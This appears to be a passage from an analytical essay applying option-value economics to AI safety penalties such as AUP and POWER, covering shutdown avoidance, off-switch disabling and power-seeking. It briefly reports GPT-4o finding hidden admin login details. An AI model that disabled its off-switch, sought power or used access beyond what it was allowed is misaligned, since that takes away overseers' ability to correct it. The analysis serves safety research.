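Under Traeger's rule, an irreversible step is worth taking now only if its net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value. An agent that compares acting now with never acting omits both option values. If the designer subtracts their sum from the agent's reward for the step, the agent will decide correctly. Traeger wrote about ecosystems and investments, so applying the rule to AI penalties is an inference. Neither Traeger nor the designers of AUP state it.

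In the forest example, altering the forest has a net present value of 1 whether the later gain or loss is 3 (high stakes) or 1 (low stakes). The right charge, like Arrow and Fisher's tax, is 1.5 for the high-stakes project and 0.5 for the low-stakes one, so the agent should alter the forest only when the stakes are low. No single charge produces this result, because the agent alters the forest in both cases if the charge is below 1 and in neither if it is above 1.

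Relative reachability has this fault because altering the forest rules out the same states whatever the stakes, so a fixed weight produces the same penalty for both projects. AUP could distinguish the projects, because attainable value depends on the size of the rewards. But the scaling term that removes the effect of arbitrary units also removes the difference in stakes.

A fixed weight can work if it multiplies a quantity that grows with the stakes and has the same units as the reward. If the penalty is λ times the lost option value, any λ between 2/3 and 2 leads to the right decision in both projects. The designer can therefore set the weight roughly, but still has to know what is at stake.

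Turner and colleagues (2022) derive an exact weight of this kind for an agent that learns its goal later. If the agent has a chance p of learning the goal at each step, attainable value should have a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to the average reward. The weight is 1/9 if learning the goal takes ten steps on average, and 1 if it takes two. The sooner a designer plans to correct the agent, the more they should therefore care about preserving what it can do.

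### Charging for options held or options lost

Now suppose that the agent does account for learning, but a designer who worries about its power penalizes it for the options it holds. In the high-stakes project, waiting is worth 1.5. Altering the forest is worth 1 and incurs no penalty, because it leaves the agent with no options. If the penalty is a fraction φ of the option value the agent holds, waiting is worth only 1.5(1 − φ), which is less than 1 when φ is above one third. The agent then alters the forest at once, a mistake it would not have made without the penalty.

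This result is also a deduction from the example, not a published finding. More generally, if a project has a positive net present value but waiting is better, the charge reverses the decision once φ exceeds the real option value divided by the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. A smaller charge is enough when investing now and waiting are closer in value. For Pindyck's widget factory, the threshold is $86 divided by $386, or 22 percent.

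A penalty on changes in option value, compared with doing nothing, does not have this effect. Doing nothing preserves the forest, so waiting incurs no penalty and altering the forest does. In the high-stakes project, the agent waits however heavily the penalty is weighted. The agent can still be too cautious, because a weight above 1 makes it wait in the low-stakes project too.

The charge has to penalize losses in option value, though. If it instead penalized gains and rewarded losses, altering the forest in the high-stakes project would earn the agent a bonus of 1.5λ. The agent would then alter the forest whenever λ was above one third, the same threshold as for the charge on options held. The table shows each charge at a rate of one half.

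| Charge | High stakes: value of waiting, altering | Choice | Low stakes: value of waiting, altering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 1 | Wait | 0.5, 1 | Alter |
| On option value held | 0.75, 1 | Alter | 0.25, 1 | Alter |
| On gains and losses alike | 1.5, 0.25 | Wait | 0.5, 0.75 | Alter |
| On gains, with a payment for losses | 1.5, 1.75 | Alter | 0.5, 1.25 | Alter |

The fault doesn't appear in every environment. In the grids with the crate and the walking person, Turner and colleagues tried a version of AUP that rewards the agent for losing power. Until the agent learned its goal, it behaved just as it did under ordinary AUP.

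Their main experiment in those two grids tested whether AUP keeps an agent useful for a goal it learns only halfway through. Over 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent outscored an agent without a penalty 78 percent of the time in the crate grid, but only 49 percent of the time in the grid with the person. They could not explain the difference. These results suggest that preserving attainable value for random goals is an imperfect substitute for quasi-option value, even in a small world.

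Comparing with inaction also fails to protect an option that inaction would destroy. If a fire were about to burn down the forest, AUP would penalize the agent for putting it out but not for letting it burn.

### Charging for information

Gathering information increases what an agent can attain, so penalizing such increases discourages the agent from gathering it. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing about the forest, but the agent can survey the soil before deciding whether to alter the forest. The agent's expected later payoff is zero without a survey, whether it alters the forest or does nothing, and 1.5 with one. A penalty on changes in this expected payoff therefore falls on the survey and not on altering the forest. If the penalty rate is above one third, the agent alters the forest without surveying first.

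This problem concerns facts about the world. AUP calculates attainable value for each auxiliary goal as if the agent already knew that goal, so learning what the principal wants incurs no penalty. AUP also assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in. The problem therefore arises only when a designer extends AUP to agents that lack this knowledge, which includes most agents outside a gridworld.

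*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, models a company that can deploy a system now, wait, or run a pilot. If the company waits, it keeps the decision open but learns nothing about using the system. A pilot costs something and is worthwhile only because it improves what the company can do when it decides later. A penalty on gains in ability would therefore apply to the pilot, even though a pilot is the more cautious way to find out whether deployment would work.

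Designers can also undervalue information by measuring it badly. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that check stored information before relying on it, considers scoring each check by how much it reduces the expected loss from the action the agent already plans to take. That score is never positive, so an agent that used it would never check anything. The results of a survey of the forest may be good or bad, but on average they leave the expected loss from altering the forest unchanged. The survey is valuable only because bad results would change the agent's decision.

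Exempting all information from the penalty would be too broad, because some information gives an agent new access. GPT-4o, for example, gained such access when it found the hidden login details for a shop's administration site. A designer could instead exempt only information that helps the agent choose among things it is already allowed to do.

### Options the reward already includes

A penalty meant to correct for ignoring learning is a mistake if the agent already accounts for learning. Turner and colleagues' agent expects to learn its goal, so its objective already includes the value of keeping options open. Suppose such an agent faces a forest project with a later gain or loss of 1.5. Waiting is worth 0.75 and altering the forest is worth 1, so the agent should alter it. If the designer also subtracts the option value of 0.75 from the value of altering the forest, it falls to 0.25 and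 the agent wrongly waits.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies the work of Dixit, Pindyck, Arrow and Fisher to irreversible actions that AI systems could take on a computer, such as executing a trade. Li argues that standard expected-value optimization commits too early because it treats each decision as a single calculation. That criticism is fair for an agent that leaves out the later choice and compares only altering the forest, worth 1, with never altering it, worth 0. But the 1.5 from waiting is also an expected value, so an agent that maximizes expected value over the whole sequence of decisions will wait when it should.

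Whether an agent needs the extra penalty depends on how its designers built it. In an assistance game, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it, only the human knows the goal at first, and the robot updates its beliefs about the goal after each human action. An agent with a fixed reward is not uncertain about its goal, so it does not value waiting to learn it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that few researchers had studied assistance games as a way to train assistants. The method requires a model of how people will respond, and the calculations had seemed intractable, although the paper solves complex games of this kind.

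For an agent that already values learning, a penalty should cover only the options its reward omits. An obvious candidate is the principal's ability to correct the agent. In the earlier off-switch example, where an action is worth either 4 or −2 to a human, disabling the switch lowers her expected value by 1. If the bad outcome were −12, it would lower it by 6. The agent's gain from staying on could be the same in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on what the agent can attain would not reflect the difference.

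A person's ability to stop the agent is an option only if the agent will obey. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work which found that a sequence of decisions must include a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a later decision that matters to be a real option. The right to stop the agent is not credible if the agent might ignore the off switch.

### When the agent gains what the principal loses

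In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the gains and losses from developing land affect the same society. But when an agent disables its off-switch, the principal permanently loses the ability to stop it, while the agent keeps options it would have lost by shutting down.

The usual economic remedy would be to penalize the agent by exactly the amount the principal loses, so that it disables the switch only if it gains more than that. This makes sense for a factory that pays for its pollution, because its goods are a real benefit, but less sense for an agent with a mistaken goal, whose gain may be worth nothing to anyone else. If the agent expects to gain 100 by staying on, a penalty of 1 or 6 won't deter it; the penalty has to exceed the agent's own gain. This is a good reason for AUP to penalize gains, and it doesn't arise when a single decision-maker holds all the options.

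Some irreversible steps shift options from the agent to people. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot makes binding commitments that restrict its own future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. An agent that bound itself to obey a stop command would lose options but give its principal a more reliable way to stop it. AUP would penalise that commitment if it lowered the agent's attainable values, whereas a penalty on the principal's losses would not.

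### When holding back is also irreversible

Precautions can also be irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early. But the equipment that prevents it, such as scrubbers at a coal-burning power station, is a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood.

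*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the savings from waiting nearly equal the added damage. Society can spend $2 billion now to end a source of pollution, or decide in ten years, when it will know whether each ton does 50 percent more harm than the current estimate or 50 percent less. Acting now has a net present value of $0.5 billion. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant decays by 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and society should act now.

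Greater uncertainty makes waiting the better choice again, even with the slower decay. If the harm per ton will either double or disappear, waiting is better by $0.341 billion. Society would adopt the policy after bad news either way, so the extra uncertainty matters only because society would regret an early investment more after good news.

Climate models differ on whether irreversible climate damage or sunk investment matters more. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, cites one model in which uncertainty raised the optimal emission cuts by about half, another in which sunk investment mattered more than climate damage short of catastrophe, and a third in which the way the uncertainty was resolved made little difference. In Ha-Duong's own calculations, climate damage usually mattered more. In a simplified model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating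 Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

An AI agent that holds back might miss a deadline or leave a patient untreated for too long. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing doesn't count these harms, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

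The written specification for an AI model in *SIGMA* (2026) resolves the conflict in favour of caution. Under the specification, the model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance where effects might be irreversible, on the grounds that people can usually revisit missed opportunities but cannot undo catastrophic errors. The model should also avoid gaining more capability or influence than its task requires, even if a user offers it.

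This is more cautious than option theory. Quasi-option value does not require risk aversion, although Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility produces "something of the feel of risk aversion" (quoted in Basili and Fontini, 2005, *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*). In the high-stakes forest project, waiting has both the better average and the narrower range of outcomes, so the two approaches agree. In the low-stakes project, altering the forest brings 2 or 0 and waiting brings 1 or 0. Option theory favours altering it, while the specification could favour waiting. Accepting a lower average for a narrower range is more like buying insurance than holding an option, and it can be worthwhile if the worst outcome is terrible, even for an agent that will never learn anything more.

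When the probabilities are unknown, Basili and Fontini calculate quasi-option value with both a high and a low valuation of the underlying asset and use the larger result, which makes delay more attractive. For an offshore oil field, the two results were $38.9 million and $38.5 million, so this extra caution made little difference. The oil market kept the range narrow, but a designer who is unsure about an agent's possible goals has nothing comparable to narrow it.

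### When learning favours the less flexible choice

Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the claim that people who expect to learn more should keep more options open. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. The claim is less reliable in other cases. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some of its own conclusions need changing when a planner can choose any level of development.

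Larry Epstein published a more general test in 1980, which Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, restate. A decision-maker chooses a, learns something about an unknown fact x, and then chooses b. If p lists the probabilities she gives to the possible values of x, the best she can expect for a given a is

$$j(a,p)=\max_b \sum_x p(x)\,U(x,a,b).$$

Better information spreads out the beliefs she might end up with but leaves their average equal to her current belief. If the slope of j with respect to a is convex in p, then by Jensen's inequality this spread raises the average benefit of increasing a slightly, so she should choose a higher a. If the slope is concave, she should choose a lower a. If it is neither, this test can't determine whether a should be higher or lower. Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition,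 so they had to derive a different one.

Salanié and Treich show that if reversing a decision becomes steadily more expensive, rather than being impossible, the prospect of learning can push the first decision either way, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest example. Sometimes it has no effect. For example, an investor who will pay to rearrange her portfolio after hearing news should hold the same portfolio today as if she expected no news, provided that the cost depends only on the size of the change and she can hold any amount of each asset.

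Their explanation is that a person who expects to be well informed worries less about later mistakes, and so can accept choices that make mistakes worse. Suppose an agent must decide today whether to permanently replace a company's old system. The company will have one of two equally likely needs. The old system is worth 1 in either case. The new one is worth 3 if the agent configures it for the right need and −3 if it doesn't. If nobody will know the need in time, the new system is worth 0 on average and the agent should keep the old one. If the company will know in time, the new system is worth 3 and the agent should replace the old one. To correct an agent that ignored this learning, a designer would have to reward the irreversible step rather than penalize it.

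Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that real exceptions are uncommon. They argue that several conditions thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so a model that fails them may still show it. They also dispute how others identify the flexible choice. In one of Epstein's models, a firm buys equipment before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can make the firm buy more equipment or less, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. Epstein counted this as a violation. Narain and colleagues reply that buying less is not always more flexible, because the purchase that leaves the most freedom can depend on the details of the problem.

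In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) accept some exceptions to the irreversibility effect. They find, for example, that it fails when the decision-maker is very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

For AI agents, the effect is best supported for all-or-nothing steps, such as disabling an off-switch. How much money or computing power an agent should acquire is a matter of degree, and the prospect of learning could justify acquiring more or less.

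## Why averages fail over an open-ended set of goals

A penalty on power needs a number for every position an agent could reach, and POWER computes it by averaging over a goal distribution. Tarsney asks how well we can compare positions when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He finds that some comparisons hold under any distribution but others depend on which one is used, and that no other measure of power can avoid this dependence.

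### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney puts the agent in a decision tree, where its choices and some chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes. Any plan for getting through the tree gives a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of the outcomes. An agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, and a larger set means more power. He studies four of the possible meanings of "larger".

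| Relation | Position X gives more power than position Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Chooses X more often |
| Interiority | X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X passes the inclusion test after we relabel Y's outcomes | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
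| Permuted interiority | X passes the interiority test after we relabel Y's outcomes | Chooses X more often |

A random agent maximizes expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules nothing out in advance. Tarsney also assumes that the agent almost surely cares which outcome occurs.

An agent that can enter B or C has more power, by inclusion, than one that can only enter B. But some agents with random goals will like B best and gain nothing from being able to enter C. Interiority is a stronger condition than inclusion. Suppose an agent faces a one-third chance of each of three outcomes whatever it does, but could move to a position where it can raise the chance of any one of them to 3/5. Every agent that cares which outcome occurs gains from the move and would take some risk to make it. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes would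 accept up to a 44 percent chance of getting nothing. Tarsney suggests that money and computing power may work roughly like this, since they help with almost any goal.

Turning left at the junction leads to A, and turning right leads to B or C, so neither turn's options include the other's. But if we swap the names of A and B, the lottery on the left becomes one of those on the right, so turning right gives more power by permuted inclusion.

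This third relation can rank a position higher without making agents any more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the outcomes A, B and C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives more power. But C has the same chance in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. These two preferences are equally likely. The second lower lottery only benefits agents that would have gone down without it.

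Tarsney argues that these relations cover several things that people have called useful for most goals, including survival and free information. An agent that survives can still do nothing, and so get roughly the lottery it would have got by being destroyed, and an agent that receives free information can ignore it. Both survival and free information therefore pass the inclusion test, at least with some idealization. This is his reply to the objection that such results may seem trivial, for which he quotes the philosopher Gallow's complaint that if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then of course power is useful. He accepts a more serious limitation, which is that most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and inclusion can't rank those.

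### Two positions that no measure can rank for everyone

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one random agents will tend to choose. With three outcomes, the proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

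An easy-to-please agent values two of the three outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the other two at 0.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A complete ranking has to put one position above the other or rank them equal. Putting the position that rules out an outcome on top is wrong for a population of hard-to-please agents, who each love only one outcome. Putting the position that makes one outcome more likely on top is wrong for a population of easy-to-please agents, who each hate only one. Ranking the positions equal is wrong for both populations. Both can be symmetric across the three outcomes, with the one that an agent loves or hates equally likely to be any of them. These populations break the condition that nothing is ruled out in advance, but populations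 that meet it can come as close to them as we like.

Tarsney considers a seemingly neutral measure, which averages the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes. This measure is 0.69 for ruling out an outcome and 0.65 for raising the probability of one. Ruling out scores higher because the measure gives pairs of outcomes as much weight as single outcomes, which amounts to assuming that half of all agents are easy to please.

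Average attainable value also requires an assumption about the share of agents that are easy to please. If that share is q, ruling out an outcome is worth 1/2 + q/2 on average, and raising one is worth 3/5 + q/5. Ruling out therefore has the higher average when q is above one third, but most agents choose it only when q is above one half. When q is 40 percent, for example, ruling out has the higher average (0.70 against 0.68), although 60 percent of agents would choose raising.

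More generally, an agent prefers to rule out its worst outcome if its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. With independent uniform utilities, two thirds of agents meet this condition, and the averages are 0.625 for ruling out and 0.60 for raising. So POWER ranks the two positions when given a distribution of utilities. Tarsney's proof shows that no ranking can be complete and predict what agents will choose without such information.

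### Describing the same room twice

At the junction, the average reward for a very patient agent is 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. Suppose a modeller describes room A in more detail, treating sitting by the window for good and sitting by the door for good as separate outcomes with independent uniform rewards. The average on the left rises to 2/3. Because the hall still adds a step, turning left is now slightly better on average at any discount rate below 1. The share of goals for which turning right is best falls from two thirds to half. With a third place to sit, the average on the left rises to 3/4 and turning right is best for only two fifths of goals.

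Thorstad's Dreamland relied on designers adding states to the world. Here, a longer description of the unaltered building has the same effect, unless the modeller gives both seats equal reward.

Recording the agent's actions in the state can remove all differences in POWER. Suppose the agent has two buttons in every state, including in room A, where neither does anything. If the state includes a log of every button press, each press leads to a new state. If rewards are also independent across states, every position leads to the same endlessly branching tree, so room A has as much POWER as the hall. No sensible goal depends on the log, but excluding it for that reason requires a judgement about goals.

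The counting theorems also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. In Krakovna and Kramar's result, at least 90 percent of goals favour avoiding shutdown when there are nine lasting alternatives to it. If we split each alternative in two, that guaranteed share rises to about 95 percent, and if we count all nine as one, it falls to 50 percent.

Heitzig and Potham had this problem in mind when they chose sets of states as goals. They decided against making each final state a separate goal, partly because the list of goals would then grow whenever a more detailed model of the world split one state into several. "Dinner is ready by eight" remains one goal however many ways of laying the table the model distinguishes, but somebody still has to choose which goals go on the list.

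### How fast the best option improves

When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n options has an average value of n/(n + 1), which levels off as n grows because no reward can exceed 1.

Suppose rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that very high rewards are rare but have no upper limit. The best of n options is then worth

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

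To see why, imagine n light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution, with an average of one year. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n years on average. Under an exponential distribution, a bulb's age doesn't affect how much longer it is expected to last, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years on average, and so on until the last bulb burns for one more year. The average lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb is the sum of these waits, which grows slowly but without limit as n increases.

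The table compares three distributions, all with an average reward of 1. In the last column, the chance that a reward exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x², so extremely high rewards are more common than in the other two.

| Number of options | Uniform between 0 and 2 | Exponential | Falling as 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
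| 100 | 1.98 | 5.19 | 8.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 7.49 | 28.03 |

Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds 0.02 in the uniform column and about 19 in the last one. A designer who set a penalty's weight from the uniform column would barely penalize a gain that is enormous in the last column. The ranking of positions can also change between columns. A room that gives a reward of 3 for every goal is better than 100 uniform options but worse than 100 exponential ones.

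The same thing happens with Tarsney's two positions, ruling out an outcome and raising one. With exponential utilities, both average exactly 4/3, and agents split evenly between them.

Some reward distributions have no finite average. If the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x, a single room has an infinite average, and so do a hundred rooms. Turner and colleagues avoid this by requiring rewards to have upper and lower bounds. The average is then finite, but it can depend heavily on the bound. With this distribution, one room is worth 7.9 on average if we cap rewards at 1,000, and 14.8 if we cap them at a million. I don't see how anyone could find the right cap by studying the rooms.

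### An endless list of goals

A modeller who can't choose between goals can give them all the same probability only if the list of goals is finite. The list might instead be endless, for example if the possible goals are to collect exactly one stamp, exactly two, exactly three and so on. If each of these goals has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has a probability of zero, the total is zero. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any distribution over the whole list has to favour some goals over others.

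Suppose the left door lets an agent achieve every odd-numbered goal and the right door every even-numbered one. If goal k has probability (1/2)^k, an agent that takes the left door succeeds two thirds of the time. Renumbering the goals could give the right door the higher success rate instead.

We could instead measure the share of goals each door achieves among the first thousand, then the first million, and see where it settles. In the usual order, each door's share settles at half. But if we list two even numbers for every odd one (2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on), every goal still appears exactly once, and the right door's share settles at two thirds. Tarsney, Turner and colleagues, and Krakovna and Kramar all avoid this dependence on order by assuming a finite number of outcomes or states.

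### Putting goals on one scale

Averaging over goals also requires a common unit of utility. If we double every number in the utility function for one goal, an agent with that goal makes the same choices as before, but the goal now counts twice as much in the average.

Tarsney gives every agent utilities between 0 and 1. The choice of scale doesn't affect his relations, which depend only on which position each agent prefers, but it can change which position has the higher average. On this scale, when 40 percent of agents are easy to please, ruling out an outcome is worth 0.70 on average and raising one is worth 0.68. If each agent's utilities must instead add up to 1, an easy-to-please agent values its two good outcomes at 1/2 each. Ruling out an outcome is then worth 0.50 on average and raising one is worth 0.52, so the ranking reverses even though the agents and their choices are the same.

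Heitzig and Potham treat goals as all-or-nothing, which puts them on a common scale. No goal can be worth more than 1, so no "utility monster" with huge utilities can dominate the total. This is a reasonable rule for a robot that serves many people, but it counts finding a pen as much as finding a cure unless someone adds weights.

### What choices can reveal about goals

A person's choices between menus can't supply the missing scale, because they don't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Someone who meets Kreps's conditions chooses between menus as if she added up the value of the best item for each of her possible tastes. If keeping salad on the menu is worth 0.9 to her, she might think there is a 90 percent chance that she will prefer salad by 1 unit, or a 10 percent chance that she will prefer it by 9 units. Her choice of menu depends only on the product of probability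 and intensity, so we can't infer which from her choice. Adding lotteries to the menus, as Dekel and colleagues do, helps identify which tastes she might have, but not how likely each one is, because a change in intensity can always offset a change in probability.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates the two by adding public signals. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and chooses an order size tomorrow. Only the retailer will know the level of demand, so the contract can't depend on it, but the contract can offer different sets of order sizes depending on whether consumer confidence, which everyone can observe, is high or low.

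Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and a large order is worth having only when demand is high. The retailer is indifferent between a 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting a large order when confidence is high and a 6-point increase when it is low. Because the profit from a large order is the same in both cases, it cancels out, and the retailer must believe that high demand is three times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar comparison implies that low demand is half as likely when confidence is high, the only beliefs that fit are a 60 percent chance of high demand when confidence is high and a 20 percent chance when it is low.

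Once the probabilities are known, the retailer's other choices reveal the intensity of each taste in a common unit, which an average over goals requires. The method needs at least as many signals as possible tastes, and each signal must shift the probabilities in a different way, so a principal with a hundred possible goals would need at least a hundred signals. The method also assumes that confidence affects only how likely high demand is, not how much a large order is worth when demand is high. Sadowski shows that choices between contracts can't test this assumption.

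Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, instead recover what a person expects to find out before choosing. They mention a scientist convicted of insider trading, whose internet searches about how regulators investigate it gave him away. In their model, someone who would pay nothing for useful information probably expects to have it already. Menus with only two items are enough to identify all the hidden information that matters to the person's decisions. But if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world, their method can't identify the person's probabilities either.

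Both methods measure the beliefs and tastes of whoever makes the choices. They might help a company work out how much it cares about each task it could later give an agent. A regulator's choices would reveal only the regulator's opinion of what the agent wants.

### Goals nobody has listed

A person may want flexibility without being able to say what for, and Dekel and colleagues extended Kreps's theorem with this case in mind. If a company pays to keep a spare room but can't name a use for it, we can still describe the company as having a list of possible payoffs, one of which depends on the room. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether such a decision-maker really foresees these payoffs or only acts as if it did.

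Their theory requires a list of the things she might eventually choose, such as the dishes on the menu, so it allows for unforeseen reasons but not unforeseen dishes. It also requires her to have settled preferences between menus. Suppose an agent wants to seal a room that no listed goal requires. If we allow a 1 percent chance of an unlisted goal that requires the room, and value that goal at 100, sealing the room reduces expected value by 1. If we value the goal at 10,000, the reduction is 100. The principal has no evidence for choosing either value over the other.

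Business researchers have argued about a similar problem. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, claim that real-options reasoning breaks down when a project's agenda can change. The holder of a stock option waits for news they can't influence and can tell from the market price whether to exercise. But a firm developing a new technology learns by acting, and discovers possibilities it hadn't considered when it started.

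This makes it hard to know when to stop. A failed trial doesn't show that a technology can't work, because it might still work with more time or for other customers. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". The managers running a project also have more to lose from its cancellation than the executives who see it as one of many. At one firm, people called the list of projects due for cancellation "death row", and some of the projects on it repeatedly avoided cancellation.

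Suppose a firm can pay 10 for a trial that succeeds half the time. Success leads to a profit of 30. If the trial fails, the firm should stop, because continuing would lose 60. If it always stops after a failure, the trial is worth 5 on average after subtracting its cost. If it continues after a fraction f of failures, the trial is worth 5 − 30f, so the firm shouldn't run it if it would continue after more than one failure in six.

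Adner and Levinthal conclude that the method suits projects with a fixed purpose, a deadline and clear grounds for stopping, such as an overseas factory or a licence. A firm can impose these limits on other projects, but it may then abandon useful discoveries.

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that option value comes from the future choices that a flexible agenda creates. Besides quitting a project, a firm can change its scale or find another use for it. They add that a firm can't fix its grounds for stopping in advance without ignoring what it will learn. Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that discovering new initiatives is different from having privileged access to a set of initiatives that the firm specified beforehand.

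McGrath and colleagues are right that open-ended projects can be valuable for the choices they create. But an option's value is an average of maximums, and nobody can calculate a maximum over choices that nobody has identified yet, so a high valuation for such a project is mostly a guess about what it will discover. The argument about stopping also applies to AI agents, because a company that lets a research agent's task change as it makes discoveries will usually have some reason to run it for another month. The right to stop the agent is therefore worth less than the company would calculate by assuming a fixed task.

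### Partial remedies

One response is to rank two positions only when every distribution ranks them the same way, as inclusion does. This doesn't need a scale or any probabilities, but it leaves most pairs unranked and still depends on the description. Survival passes the inclusion test only if being destroyed and staying idle lead to the same outcomes, and an agent that wants to be shut down would treat them as different.

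Turner and colleagues go further by counting, across all shuffled versions of a distribution, how many give one state more POWER than another. They point out that counting the versions equally is an assumption, because some may be more likely than others. The count also compares only two states at a time, so most versions may put shutdown below the left room, and most may put the left room below the right room, without most of them producing that whole order.

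Another remedy is to base the distribution on how developers train agents. Tarsney's result suggests this remedy, because any measure that ranks every position and predicts behaviour has to use information about where the agents' goals come from. That information can be incomplete. For example, to rank his two positions by their average on the 0-to-1 scale, we only need to know whether more than a third of agents are easy to please.

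Training may not provide a distribution of goals to average over. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly from the goals that fit it. But if a goal fits, so does the same goal with every reward doubled any number of times, so the set of goals is unbounded and has no uniform distribution. Their theorem avoids this problem by shuffling the rewards of one goal at a time, but an average over goals can't avoid it. The set also doesn't restrict rewards for states the agent never visited in training, which are the states an evaluator most needs to know about.

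A cautious evaluator could use a range of distributions. If between 40 and 70 percent of agents are easy to please, ruling out an outcome has a higher average than raising one throughout the range. If the range is 20 to 50 percent, the ranking is uncertain, and the evaluator has to decide which mistake would be worse. With no information about the share of easy-to-please agents, ruling out an outcome is worth anything from 0.5 to 1, and raising one is worth 0.6 to 0.8. A principal who wants a guaranteed minimum should then prefer raising, while a regulator who charges for the highest possible power should charge more for ruling out. This approach still needs limits on the range, because if it includes distributions with ever longer tails, the highest possible value and the charge are both infinite.

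Tarsney points to an exception for agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent's goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. If an agent can give any outcome a 95 percent chance, it gets within 0.05 of the best possible result on a 0-to-1 scale.

Even nearly absolute power isn't better for every agent. Suppose it gives an agent a 95 percent chance of its chosen outcome and splits the remaining 5 percent equally between the other two. An easy-to-please agent then gets 0.975, slightly less than the 1 it gets by ruling out its worst outcome. On average, though, nearly absolute power is better unless at least about 95 percent of agents are easy to please. The comparison also relies on bounded utilities, since on a scale with no upper limit, a 5 percent chance of missing the best outcome could greatly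 reduce an agent's expected utility.

How much this helps depends on what agents can realistically achieve. Tarsney contrasts a future in which some agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power with one like the present, in which even the most powerful people are far from it and pursuing power is risky and costly. A ban on seizing control of everything would be justified under almost any goal distribution. But a penalty must also cover smaller steps that gain one ability and give up another, and for many of these, the choice of distribution determines which step is penalized more.

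## When fewer options give more power

A person who chooses alone and has settled preferences never loses by gaining an option, because they can leave it unused. For the same reason, an extra plan never lowers an agent's POWER, and Kreps similarly assumed that a longer menu is never worse. But this reasoning applies only if nothing else changes when the option appears, and other people may act differently once they know about it.

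### The buyer who can't pay more

Suppose a used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $4,000 to its owner, and both know this. The owner asks for either $9,000 or $5,000, and the buyer accepts or walks away.

| Price asked | Buyer's reply | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | Accept | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $9,000 | Walk away | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | Accept | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | Walk away | 0 | 0 |

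The buyer would accept either price, so the seller asks for $9,000. Now suppose the buyer makes himself unable to pay more than $5,000 before she names a price, and she knows it. Asking for $9,000 would get her nothing, so she asks for $5,000. The buyer has lost one of his moves, and his gain has risen from $1,000 to $5,000.

He gains only because the seller reacts. If her price is fixed at $9,000, he goes home without the car. If a fraction s of sellers won't lower their price, binding himself is worth 5,000(1 − s) dollars on average, compared with a guaranteed $1,000 if he stays free. He should therefore stay free if s is greater than 0.8.

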